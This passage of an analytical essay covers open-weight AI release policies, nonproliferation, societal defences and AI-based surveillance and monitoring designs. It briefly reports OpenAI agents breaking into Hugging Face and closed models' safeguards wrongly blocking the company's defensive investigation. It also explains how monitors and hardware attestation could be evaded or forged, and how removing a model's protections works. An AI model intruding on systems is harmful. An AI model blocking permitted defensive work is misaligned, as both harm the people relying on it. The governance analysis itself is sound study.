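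The filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still scored better than its predecessor, so filtering set Moonshot back by less than one generation. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. Tencent, another Chinese company, also filtered material on attacking software out of the training data for its Hy4 model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*.

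Hacking may be an unusually difficult case for filtering, because anyone who understands how to write software also understands a good deal about how it breaks. Knowledge of how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous is easier to separate from the rest of biology, so filtering might remove more of the danger there. But anyone who has the weights can still give a filtered model the missing documents or train it on them, so filtering is most useful for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

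Ideally, a released model would also resist later modification. That resistance has to hold against everyone who ever gets a copy, and each of them can try to break it in private as often as they like. If one of them finds a weakness, the developer can't fix the copies already in circulation.

A sensible test before release therefore asks what the model could do in the hands of someone who has removed its protections. DeepSeek adopted part of this idea in a policy published in December 2026, as reported by 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The company says it will test every model it plans to publish without the safeguards that surround its online service. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, it places the model in one of three tiers:

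- **L1:** the model is weaker than the best existing open-weight model, and DeepSeek may publish it after a safety assessment.
- **L2:** it equals or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the closed frontier, so it needs further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval from an ethics committee.
- **L3:** it equals or beats the closed frontier, and DeepSeek will publish it only if tests show an ample margin of safety.

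These tiers depend on what other companies have already released. If a less careful developer publishes a more dangerous model, that model becomes the new baseline, and DeepSeek can publish anything weaker under the easiest tier. Moonshot's stated aim, to avoid releasing weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", has the same weakness. Each company can reasonably ask how much danger its own release adds, but if they all do this, the least cautious developer sets the standard for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

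### The nonproliferation programme

Since a released model is so hard to make safe, Hendrycks and colleagues would rather keep dangerous models away from rogue actors. They base their programme on controls for weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track chips as they track fissile material, using shipping records, inventories and chips that report their location. Developers would protect weights like other sensitive secrets. AI companies would detect and block misuse of their services, much as firms that make DNA to order can refuse to supply known pathogens.

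Hendrycks and colleagues separate the easier engineering tasks, such as adding a location feature to a chip or fixing known flaws in a laboratory's computers, from "wicked problems", which have no final solution. For example, governments have to keep enforcing export controls and checking what happens to obsolete chips, and managers have to keep weighing security against productivity for as long as their laboratory operates.

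Publishing the weights defeats most of this programme, because secrecy is useless once anyone can download them and a company can't block misuse on a machine it doesn't run. Chips are the main thing left to control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also concludes that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

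The programme also needs rival governments to cooperate. China's draft export rules of autumn 2026 are partly encouraging. They would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and could restrict the use abroad of models deemed "world-leading". Alibaba has also withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. But an analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson says Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. A government with that motive would keep its best models from foreigners, including terrorists, but might give them to its own hackers. The United States also has a gap, because the White House's new voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers some closed models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

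### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made this argument, among others, in a July 2026 letter urging governments not to ban open weights. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

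Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. The Next Web quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that attackers adapt faster. Unlike a hospital, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment supports Papadatos, because the attacks exploited the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

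The Hugging Face case is good evidence that safeguards can lock out defenders, but a developer can give defenders access without publishing the weights. Anthropic, for example, gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. However, Anthropic has to choose these organisations, and it is unlikely to choose a small hospital.

Openness also allows more people to inspect a model. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation argues in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that people can fix flaws they can see. AISI uses weights for some of its safety research. These are real benefits, but a fix reaches only users who install it, and attackers will keep whichever version suits them.

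The political argument for open models matters most for a lasting settlement. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* says that open models can prevent a top-down system in which the government could interfere with access to information or services. If a single authority were in control, a model that people can run at home might be the only adviser the authority couldn't censor or switch off.

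Open weights don't spread every kind of power equally, however. A government with a million chips can run an enormous AI workforce on the same weights that give an individual one assistant, so it keeps most of its economic and military advantage. But one copy may be enough for an attack that needs only one good plan. Publishing weights could therefore equalise the power to destroy more than the power to resist a government. That is a strong reason to stop publishing models before they become capable of mass killing, but it gives little reason to restrict weaker ones. Restrictions also cost money. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent by moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

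### Models released before the settlement

Models published before a settlement begins would still be available afterwards. By Epoch AI's estimates, at least eight existing open-weight models each took roughly 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The signatories would therefore forbid laboratories to train models comparable to ones the public could already download. The old models could also become more dangerous after the signing, as people trained them further or connected them to better tools.

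If governments agree only after a closed model frightens them, open models could gain the same ability before monitoring equipment is ready. If the equipment took a year or two to prepare, as in Plan A, and open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, open models would have had that ability for five to twenty months by the time the equipment was ready. Governments could ban publication much sooner, since few companies can train such models and a ban needs no new equipment. But the ban would have to cover all of those companies, because a single holdout could publish a model for anyone to use.

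A scenario's author can avoid the problem by assuming that governments acted before any published model became dangerous. Otherwise the settlement has to control the chips that could run the models already published, or build defences against everything those models can help people do. Controlling chips gets harder if equally capable models can eventually run on a home computer. Plan A's story works only if the models already in circulation when the agreement starts do little harm on the computers people still have at home.

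## Can defences absorb attacks that nobody prevented?

Once people can run a dangerous model at home, inspectors can't take it back, and some of those people will try to do harm with it. A settlement could still survive if their attacks failed or did little damage. Some writers would rely on this from the start, letting AI spread fairly freely and concentrating on protecting potential targets.

### Protecting the targets

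*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes adaptation as reducing the harm from whatever AI is available, through avoidance, defence and remedy. If terrorists want to hack a power grid, avoidance includes international agreements to track and prosecute them, and defence includes AI that finds and repairs flaws in the grid's software. Remedy reduces the harm from attacks that still succeed, through measures such as backup power in hospitals and practice for engineers in restarting the grid.

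Bernardi and colleagues want more adaptation mainly because AI keeps getting cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Governments that relied only on controlling AI itself would have to oversee smaller and smaller developers, and perhaps eventually private citizens. The researchers think this would be both impractical and undesirable.

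Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, makes a more political version of the argument in *d/acc* (2025). He calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, because when attack is easy, either people face a constant risk of catastrophe or someone offers to protect them and then stays in charge permanently. He also thinks the protector can be the source of the danger. His example is Covid, which he says may have come from government-funded research, though its origin is still disputed.

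In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a weakness in relying on AI to refuse harmful requests. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because only the sender knows the rest of the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences placed where attacks arrive, such as email filters and browsers that block malicious websites. Their overall strategy, which they call resilience, includes preparing for shocks such as the theft of a model's weights, to prevent or limit the resulting harm.

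Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a society that relies on keeping AI scarce can lose its protection suddenly, through one leak or one cheaper way to train a model. But they assume that AI will remain a tool under human control, and they admit that some measures they favour, including the release of open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Anyone studying post-AGI scenarios has to consider that problem, although other parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme, such as early warning systems, would help whether or not AI stays under human control.

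### The resource argument

The main reason to expect defence to win is that law-abiding people will own nearly all the world's AI and can use it to find and fix weaknesses before a rogue discovers them. Bernardi and colleagues add that the best systems may stay ahead of the widely available ones, so defenders could have better AI as well as more of it. Defenders can also examine their own systems from the inside.

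Defenders could have far more chips than attackers. In Plan A's story, the world has the equivalent of 200 million H100s by the start of 2029. If defenders used 1 per cent of them to search for software flaws, they would have 2 million, compared with 300 for the forty-person laboratory. If both sides searched equally well and the chance of finding a flaw first depended only on the number of chips, the laboratory would be first to find about one flaw in 6,700.

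The at-least-one formula, however, applies to flaws as well as to people. If there were 1,000 flaws to find, the laboratory would have a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one of them first. With 10,000 flaws, the chance would be 78 per cent. Defenders could therefore find nearly every flaw first and still leave the attacker with one to use. The outcome then depends on how much damage the attacker can do with a single flaw.

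### Software is the favourable case

In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it breaks. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, but they came to be used mainly for defence. Companies also paid outsiders to report flaws and made it easier to install fixes.

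The resource argument works well here because a developer can copy a patch to a billion devices at almost no cost. If an attacker finds a flaw first, using it may reveal it, and the developer can then fix it for everyone who hasn't yet been attacked. Most of the damage is also reversible, provided victims have kept backups and the attack hasn't shut down something people need to stay alive.

Kapoor and Narayanan recall that attackers had the upper hand during the transition, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI to cause similar trouble for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack the staff to defend themselves. An attacker can start using a new model the day it comes out, whereas a hospital has to find money, test the fix and avoid interrupting patient care. Owning most of the world's AI doesn't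 protect a hospital if nobody has updated its computers.

Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore fund AI-assisted testing of these institutions and rewards for people who report flaws in their systems. Buterin suggests making equipment owners legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. The attacker may be untraceable or penniless, but a company that runs a data centre has money to lose and can improve its security. Such liability would be hard on the hospital, however, unless somebody helped it pay for the improvements.

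### Disease is much harder

Buterin illustrates a strong biological defence with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears that could have been five times worse than Covid. Scientists have just sequenced it, and people can already update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine will follow within weeks. Most people do nothing at first, because buildings already filter and ventilate their air. Later, about 60 per cent put on a mask when their tester detects the virus nearby, and stay at home if they test positive. Together with the filters, this ends the outbreak in two months.

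An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose that without precautions each would infect three others, and that the careful 60 per cent never pass the virus on. The average falls from 3 to 1.2, so air filtration has to stop only 17 per cent of the remaining infections. If each person would otherwise infect ten others, filtration has to stop 75 per cent. If the precautions only halve how much the careful people spread the virus, the figures rise to 52 and 86 per cent. Buterin's story is therefore plausible for a moderately contagious disease with good equipment, but stopping a highly contagious one would take very effective filters.

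Early detection gives people more time to act. If infections start from one person and double every three days, there are 100 after about 20 days, 10,000 after 40 and a billion after 90. Finding the outbreak at 100 infections instead of 10,000 would gain about three weeks. The future cities Buterin imagines find outbreaks early by testing wastewater. But even an alarm at 100 infections would leave only ten weeks before the billionth infection, and factories might need longer to make masks or vaccines for everyone.

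More AI won't necessarily remove this delay. AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people still have to manufacture it, deliver it and agree to take it. Clean indoor air, by contrast, can be in place before an attack and works without anybody knowing which airborne germ is coming. Nielsen observes that whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on its surroundings, including how well people's immune systems respond. A world with clean indoor air would therefore have fewer germs capable of causing a pandemic, even if attackers knew just as much biology.

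Defenders can also stop an attack before any germ exists, because the attacker still needs materials and equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA more effectively, tracking access to dangerous materials and having trusted experts look for gaps. These measures could help whether or not the attacker uses AI. But screening has to work at every supplier. If there were 200 suppliers and each had a 99 per cent chance of screening properly, the chance that all of them did would be 13 per cent. An attacker would still have to find a careless supplier, and a careful one might report the attempt.

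### When more resources are not enough

Clean air would be expensive, but comparing its cost with that of an attack can be misleading. If it cost $100 a person, protecting 8 billion people would cost $800 billion. That is eight million times the cost of a $100,000 attack, but less than 1 per cent of what the world produces in a year, and the same equipment would work against many attacks. Defenders can accept spending far more than attackers when one affordable defence covers a whole class of threats. They are in much more trouble if every new attack requires another worldwide defence, or if no defence exists at any price.

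Defenders also need warning, because they can only use their lead if they know what to prepare for. Kembery cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 five years later. Defenders would have that time to protect whatever the model could attack, or only months if someone published the weights of a similar model.

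Even Buterin, a leading supporter of decentralised defence, accepts that society may need extra time. As an emergency measure, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies all gave their approval each week. Each approval would cover every such chip at once, so no government could exempt its own army. He admits that this could only be temporary, because he expects a laptop to be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today. The plan would also stop working if rogues had enough unregulated hardware.

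Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, tries a response and measures the result. Britain reduced pedestrian deaths this way, partly through speed limits and safety campaigns. Smoking took decades to tackle even after people widely understood its dangers. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage may be permanent. Even if survivors learned what went wrong, they could not reverse a first failure that killed a large part of humanity.

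### Attackers who don't fear retaliation

Ordinary crime is manageable partly because most people don't want to go to prison. In a simple model, punishment deters an attacker if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by how much the attacker would mind the punishment, exceeds what they expect to gain. Someone in the apocalyptic residual may already accept death, and so may hardly mind being punished. Threatening their country or family won't deter them if they want those destroyed too.

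In their research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher apply this to a world with light regulation, where they expect advanced AI to reach terrorists eventually. The threat of mutual destruction can't deter suicide terrorists, so defenders would have to block each offensive technology directly. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because every relevant field would need effective defences, although they think accelerating defence could still prevent some disasters.

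Defending against every kind of attack is hard even if each defence is likely to succeed. If there were ten ways to devastate civilisation and defenders had an independent 95 per cent chance of being able to stop each one, they would have only a 60 per cent chance of being able to stop all ten. Attackers could also ask an AI which route was unprotected instead of choosing at random.

Defences may still discourage some people who are willing to die, by making an attack look too difficult or too likely to fail. Military strategists call this deterrence by denial, as distinct from deterrence by punishment. A person who wants to kill millions presumably doesn't want to die while killing nobody. But denial won't deter everyone, because some attackers are deluded about their chances and others will try anyway. If eight of 8,000 attempts succeeded, a settlement could survive eight blackouts, but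 perhaps not even one pandemic that killed billions.

Barnett and Scher would consider adding strict controls on the supply chains for dangerous technologies, though they acknowledge that this would need much more government involvement than a lightly regulated world normally has. That seems a sensible compromise for biology, where no one has yet shown that defences could contain the worst diseases. But it gives up part of the original appeal, which was that society could become safe without deciding who may have which technologies.

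### Who keeps the defences working?

Defences can also decay, so people have to replace filters, update software and maintain stockpiles even during long periods without attacks. Nielsen points out that markets supply too little of this kind of protection, because much of the benefit goes to people who haven't paid for it. He considers taxing AI companies for the harms their products cause as one remedy. Buterin wants better ways to fund projects that benefit everybody, partly because openly shared technology is hard to sell.

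Kapoor and Narayanan blame governments as well. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and local authorities to do many dull tasks competently, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. They acknowledge that the American government has a poor record on resilience. This weakens their case, because defences won't stop anybody if governments could build them but don't. An online note, *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, questions whether a culture of building only defensive technology could survive until 2200. A settlement meant to last for centuries would need laws and budgets that still worked after people had forgotten the last attack.

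### How much watching do the defences need?

Some defences involve narrow surveillance, although supporters of resilience often present it as an alternative to surveillance. Defences differ considerably in what they need to observe.

| Defence | What someone has to observe | Whom it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | Whether the equipment works | Nobody |
| Software repair | Flaws in the code | Nobody |
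| Wastewater testing | Traces of disease in sewage | Usually a district, not a person |
| Detection of hackers | Activity on a protected network | Users of that network |
| Screening of DNA orders | What each customer wants to buy | The customer |

None of these defences requires a camera in every home. Clean air protects people even when nobody has noticed the attacker. Screening is more intrusive. It works better if suppliers tell one another about suspicious orders, but that means keeping records of customers who may have done nothing wrong. Barnett and Scher nevertheless think monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some biological risks with little downside. For surveillance more generally, they suggest AI monitors whose memories are wiped afterwards.

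In Buterin's story, thousands of people share readings from their air testers. Cryptography lets their devices prove that a result is correct without revealing the information behind it, and differential privacy adds random noise to hide each person's contribution. These methods can protect the data, but somebody still has to make sure the devices use them. Having AI judge people's intentions could be more intrusive. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a model would need extensive personal information to do this well, and that collecting it would create a new target for theft.

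Monitoring can stay narrow only while attackers need things that pass through a few identifiable places. A DNA supplier can check its orders without knowing what its customers do at home. If cheap machines let people make the same DNA at home, the machines themselves would have to do the checking, and someone would have to find the people who had disabled it.

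## How much surveillance would reliable prevention take?

If people can make a dangerous pathogen on a machine at home, suppliers have no orders to check. To prevent an attack, the police would have to be able to notice what anyone who might own such a machine was doing at home. Bostrom describes a system that could do this, the High-tech Panopticon, to show what very thorough preventive policing might look like.

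### The High-tech Panopticon

Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a device with cameras and microphones facing in all directions. (The Orwellian name is deliberate.) It continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a human "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest wearers who ignore repeated warnings.

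People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, as in most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Encrypting messages wouldn't protect a plotter, because the cameras record what people type and read. In another version, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch each suspicious clip, and the police see it only if at least ten of them vote to investigate.

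Bostrom thinks such a system may soon be affordable. He says that at about US$140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Covering 8 billion people would cost $1.12 trillion, so the claim holds only if world GDP is above $112 trillion. When his paper appeared in 2019, the world had about 7.7 billion people and a GDP of roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates, so the system would have cost 1.2 per cent of GDP. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, GDP was around $135 trillion and the share would have been 0.8 per cent. Nominal GDP has since grown to around $115 trillion, so the claim is now roughly right on either measure.

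The $140 is a hypothetical price, though, and Bostrom doesn't show that the system could be built for that amount. It comes to 38 cents a day, which would have to cover the device, the network, the AI and the officers. The burden would also be much heavier in poor countries. In a country with a GDP of $1,000 per person, $140 is 14 per cent of GDP. But Bostrom expects that the system could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes, and that the savings on police, courts and prisons might more than cover its cost.

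The system would also have to work everywhere people go, including remote farms, ships and eventually spacecraft. If each tag failed once in three years, more than 7 million would fail every day. Nearly all of these failures would be due to flat batteries and broken cameras, but a tag disabled by a plotter would look the same.

### Eight million false alarms

Plotters are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning mass destruction, and an AI scans everyone once, catching 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 innocent people for each plotter.

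Further checks can clear most of them. The table assumes that an officer's review and a police search are each as accurate as the AI scan, that their errors are independent, and that each one covers only the people the previous check flagged.

| Check | Innocent people still under suspicion | Plotters still under suspicion | Plotters missed so far | What it intrudes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scans everyone | 8 million | 7,920 | 80 | The daily lives of 8 billion people |
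| An officer reviews the recording | 8,000 | 7,841 | 159 | Private recordings of 8 million people |
| Police question and search | 8 | 7,762 | 238 | The homes of about 16,000 people |

Three checks reduce the number of innocent suspects from 8 million to eight, but they also triple the number of missed plotters, to 238, because each check wrongly clears a few. If each missed plotter killed a million people, about 3 per cent of the world's population would die. That toll would be horrifying, but below Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation. If a single plotter could release a germ that killed billions, prevention would require catching every plotter.

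The software and the officers who review its flags would probably make some of the same mistakes. A chemistry teacher carrying flasks home might look suspicious to both, since the officer sees the same video. If officers cleared only 90 per cent of the innocent people flagged, police would have to search the remaining 800,000. Plotters could also learn what the software looks for and practise appearing harmless.

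If the AI made a new judgement about each person every day, the same error rate would produce 8 million false alarms a day, and an innocent person would have a 31 per cent chance of at least one in a year. Reviewing them all might still be practical, since at ten minutes each it would take about 170,000 officers working eight-hour days. If a panel of 100 citizens reviewed each one instead, everyone in the world would have to judge a stranger's recording about every ten days.

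Daily scans also give the police more chances to catch someone whose preparations take weeks. If a plot takes 30 days and each day's scan has a 20 per cent chance of detecting it, the chance of detecting it at least once is 99.9 per cent, provided the daily chances are independent. The AI could therefore require much stronger evidence before it flagged anyone, which would reduce false alarms. A plot that took one afternoon would leave no time for repeated scans.

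### Locking people up in advance

Governments without a universal monitoring system might resort to preventive detention. Bostrom imagines a policy of imprisoning anyone who, based on unreliable indicators, has a more than 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that in his "easy nukes" world, once a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, that would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people.

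He is predicting how frightened people might react, and he doesn't recommend the policy. He also mentions milder versions, such as barring people under slight suspicion from buying dangerous equipment, or requiring only people on a watch list to wear the tag. A watch list would spare most of the population from wearing it, but would probably miss the founders of the forty-person laboratory, who have no violent history and think they are saving lives.

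Detention could also create new enemies. If one in a thousand of those 800,000 prisoners came out wanting to destroy the civilisation that had jailed them, there would be 800 new plotters, a tenth of the original number.

### From watching chips to watching everyone

A settlement may not need to watch everyone, because many kinds of defection require something that only a few people have. The table lists four possible systems, from least to most intrusive.

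| What someone watches | Who loses privacy | Whom it can stop | Whom it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Data-centre operators and large buyers | States and firms attempting a big hidden training run | People who run an existing model on a few chips; attackers who don't need AI |
| Materials and laboratories | Scientists, suppliers and their customers | Attackers who need pathogens, special equipment or fissile material | Hackers; builders of forbidden AI; anyone whose ingredients are as common as glass |
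| AI use | Everyone who uses a monitored AI service | Beginners who need an AI's help | Experts; people who run their own copy of a model |
| Everyone | Everyone | Almost anyone whose preparations are visible and take time | Rulers who control the system; people in states that refuse to use it |

Monitoring chips needn't affect ordinary computer users. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends monitoring only the highest-risk chips, which would leave the vast majority of the world's computing alone. Those chips would disclose only the data that inspectors need to judge what a model can do. Plan A would also closely monitor its industrial zones.

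Inspectors need access to the data centres themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that testing only the products companies sell would miss systems their owners keep private, such as those built for disinformation or cyberattacks. But inspectors could check a sample of the work instead of reading everything. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that taps a data centre's network and records evidence of its work. The operator commits to the records in advance, and inspectors check a random sample on isolated computers. If 1 per cent of the records showed a violation, a sample of 500 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one.

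People can also report what technical monitoring misses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects whistleblower programmes to be a key part of treaty verification, and suggests letting international authorities interview the staff of national AI projects. This intrudes on the staff, but it affects far fewer people than monitoring AI users would.

For biology, Bostrom suggests background checks, closer monitoring of scientists in some laboratories, and having a few well-monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have had to assess the suitability of staff with access to them. Bostrom notes that bad actors can get around these controls by looking for a country with laxer rules, and that the controls focus on samples of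 germs when information is increasingly the greater danger.

Monitoring AI use affects many more people. An AI that refuses harmful requests already has to examine every request, but it can do this without reporting anything to anyone. A company that records conversations and reports suspicious ones holds a great deal of private information, because people ask chatbots about their health, marriages and politics. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* warns that AI companies' safety monitoring could also be used for surveillance, and that users currently have no technical way to check what it covers.

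The narrower systems could miss the forty-person laboratory. If it has a copy of a powerful model and only a few chips, inspectors of large data centres won't find it. It also buys no pathogens and uses no monitored AI service, so checks on those would miss it too. A freedom tag would record the founders' screens, but a colleague might also see them and report the founders if there were a safe place to do so. A colleague is much less reliable than a tag, but also much less intrusive.

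### AI monitors that forget

Some researchers hope to avoid this trade-off with an AI that examines private information, reports only violations and forgets the rest. *Defense favoured coordination design sketches* describes an AI auditor for two organisations that don't trust each other. The organisations agree on questions for the auditor, which reads one organisation's data, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and sends both sides a report. Its servers then delete the data.

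This is useful only if people can tell that the auditor really works this way. The leading proposal is to run it in a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a chip that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how this could work for an AI service:

1. The company publishes the code that runs the model and checks requests for signs of misuse.
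2. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware.
3. The user's device compares this fingerprint with that of the published code, and sends the request only if they match.
4. The program checks the request inside the protected area. If it finds something suspicious, it passes the request to another private AI system, which decides what to do.

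An outside auditor can use the same fingerprint to confirm that every request to that program goes through the safety checks, without reading anyone's conversations. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use similar designs for private AI features. Gloria Z therefore hopes that companies will pay for much of the engineering because customers want privacy, and that governments can build their checks on top of it.

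The fingerprint proves what one program is doing, but the same machine could run another program with no safety checks. Gloria Z calculates that 1 per cent of a 10,000-chip data centre could reach the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in about 100 days. Inspectors would therefore also need to monitor electricity and network traffic, or test what was in the chips' memory.

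The hardware may also be untrustworthy. Whoever holds the manufacturer's keys could forge a signature for a chip that doesn't exist, and a government with physical access to a real chip could try to extract its secrets. These designs mainly guard against a dishonest company, but a treaty has to guard against states that can pressure chip makers. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem, and thinks relying only on manufacturers in one country would probably be unacceptable.

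Someone also has to decide what the monitor may look for. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring* proposes that the monitor and the monitored party both sign a plan, which an open-source AI then carries out in protected hardware. The AI never evaluates anything outside the plan, and both parties must sign any change. *Auditor in a box* describes a similar scheme in which the AI runs only commands that both parties have agreed on. This suits two companies or two treaty powers, because either can refuse to sign. A citizen can't refuse in the same way when the state is the monitor, so a court or parliament would have to sign on behalf of all citizens, and this protects them only if that body is willing to refuse.

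Deleting records also makes a monitor less effective. Someone might buy equipment in January, order DNA in June and rent a remote building in October. Each act is harmless alone, and an AI that wiped its memory every night would never connect them. If it kept a year of records, it could detect the pattern, but a future government could seize those records. Deletion makes it harder, too, to find out why a monitor missed an attack.

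Monitors that all ran on the same AI model would also share its weaknesses, so a plotter who found a way to fool one could fool the rest. A commenter on *Defense favoured coordination design sketches* worries about shared weaknesses in systems built on a single class of models.

A more basic objection is that good privacy technology could make bad surveillance easier to introduce. One reader of *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* argues that people who want to preserve privacy will lose out to agencies that want to spy on everyone, because the two kinds of monitoring are not very different. This is a serious concern for a system that already reads everything. Even if it deleted every conversation after reading it, a change to its instructions could make it start reporting critics of the government. The objection is weaker for narrow systems, such as software that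 measures how much work a chip does, because they can't simply be switched to monitoring conversations.

### What surveillance could cost

Rulers could use the High-tech Panopticon to find their opponents before they organised. Until now, even dictators have needed many people to watch, arrest and guard the others, and some of those people might refuse. Bostrom considers a future in which a centralised AI police force suppresses all resistance and robots replace human workers, so a ruler could kill much of the population without causing a revolt or an economic collapse. He thinks the ruler would also have less reason to do so in many such futures, since the AI police would keep the ruler in power anyway.

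Democracies could suffer too. Bostrom worries that an intolerant majority could impose its views on people who are now protected by anonymity, and that people who know they are on record may become guarded and conventional. Harriet Tubman could hardly have led people out of slavery if they had all worn surveillance tags. Total surveillance could also weaken the whistleblowing that treaty verification depends on, because an official wearing her government's camera would struggle to tell foreign inspectors about a secret violation.

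A system built to stop mass murder may also spread to lesser offences. In one of Martin's stories, an alliance of powerful groups exploits a rational fear of AGI to sell its surveillance systems, then uses them to suppress dissent. He rates lasting, expansionist totalitarianism as fairly implausible but potentially very severe. Surveillance can also expand without a conspiracy, because once cameras are everywhere, each additional use costs little, and uses such as finding a missing child will often be hard to argue against.

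Bostrom's vulnerable world argument supports only a narrow kind of policing. He says it favours the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. Other uses of surveillance would need their own justification. But cameras that could record a bomb factory would also record strike meetings and love affairs, so only laws and software would keep the system within those limits.

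Entrenchment is probably the greatest danger for a settlement that is supposed to last. If surveillance lets a government suppress every challenge, people may never be able to correct its mistakes. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that each year carries a 0.5 per cent chance of such a government taking over permanently. The chance of a takeover would then be 39 per cent within a century and 78 per cent within three centuries. If surveillance also cut the yearly risk of devastation from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it would still reduce the combined risk. But if the yearly risk of devastation without surveillance were only 0.3 per cent, surveillance would do more harm than good, at least if both outcomes were equally bad.

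Rejecting surveillance would not remove this danger. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a bad lock-in as medium in the lightly regulated Light-Touch scenario, the same as in the halt they favour. They rate it high only in the US National Project scenario. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also lists AI surveillance and lasting dictatorship as risks, but leaves them for future work.

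### Who watches the watchers?

Bostrom's main safeguard is "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must approve before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. Suppose there are five bodies, each with a 10 per cent chance of falling under a would-be dictator's control. If all five must approve and their chances are independent, the dictator has a one in 100,000 chance of controlling them all. But if each body has a 95 per cent chance of responding in time to a real emergency, all five will do so only 77 per cent of the time. Requiring any three approvals would raise that to 99.9 per cent, but would also raise the dictator's chance to about 0.9 per cent. If one person appointed all five bodies, having five would provide little protection.

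Citizens could also watch the government, which is often called two-way transparency. *Defense favoured coordination design sketches* proposes that AI systems continuously compare an institution's internal records with its public claims and flag contradictions, without giving any person access to all the data. Its example is the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty evidence from the Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions that such checks might have prevented. Current AI can do simple versions of this, but false alarms would be a problem across very large amounts of data. Continuous access to government records might also need new laws, which the institutions concerned may resist. Gloria Z suggests that protected hardware could also let outsiders verify that a government isn't using AI for surveillance.

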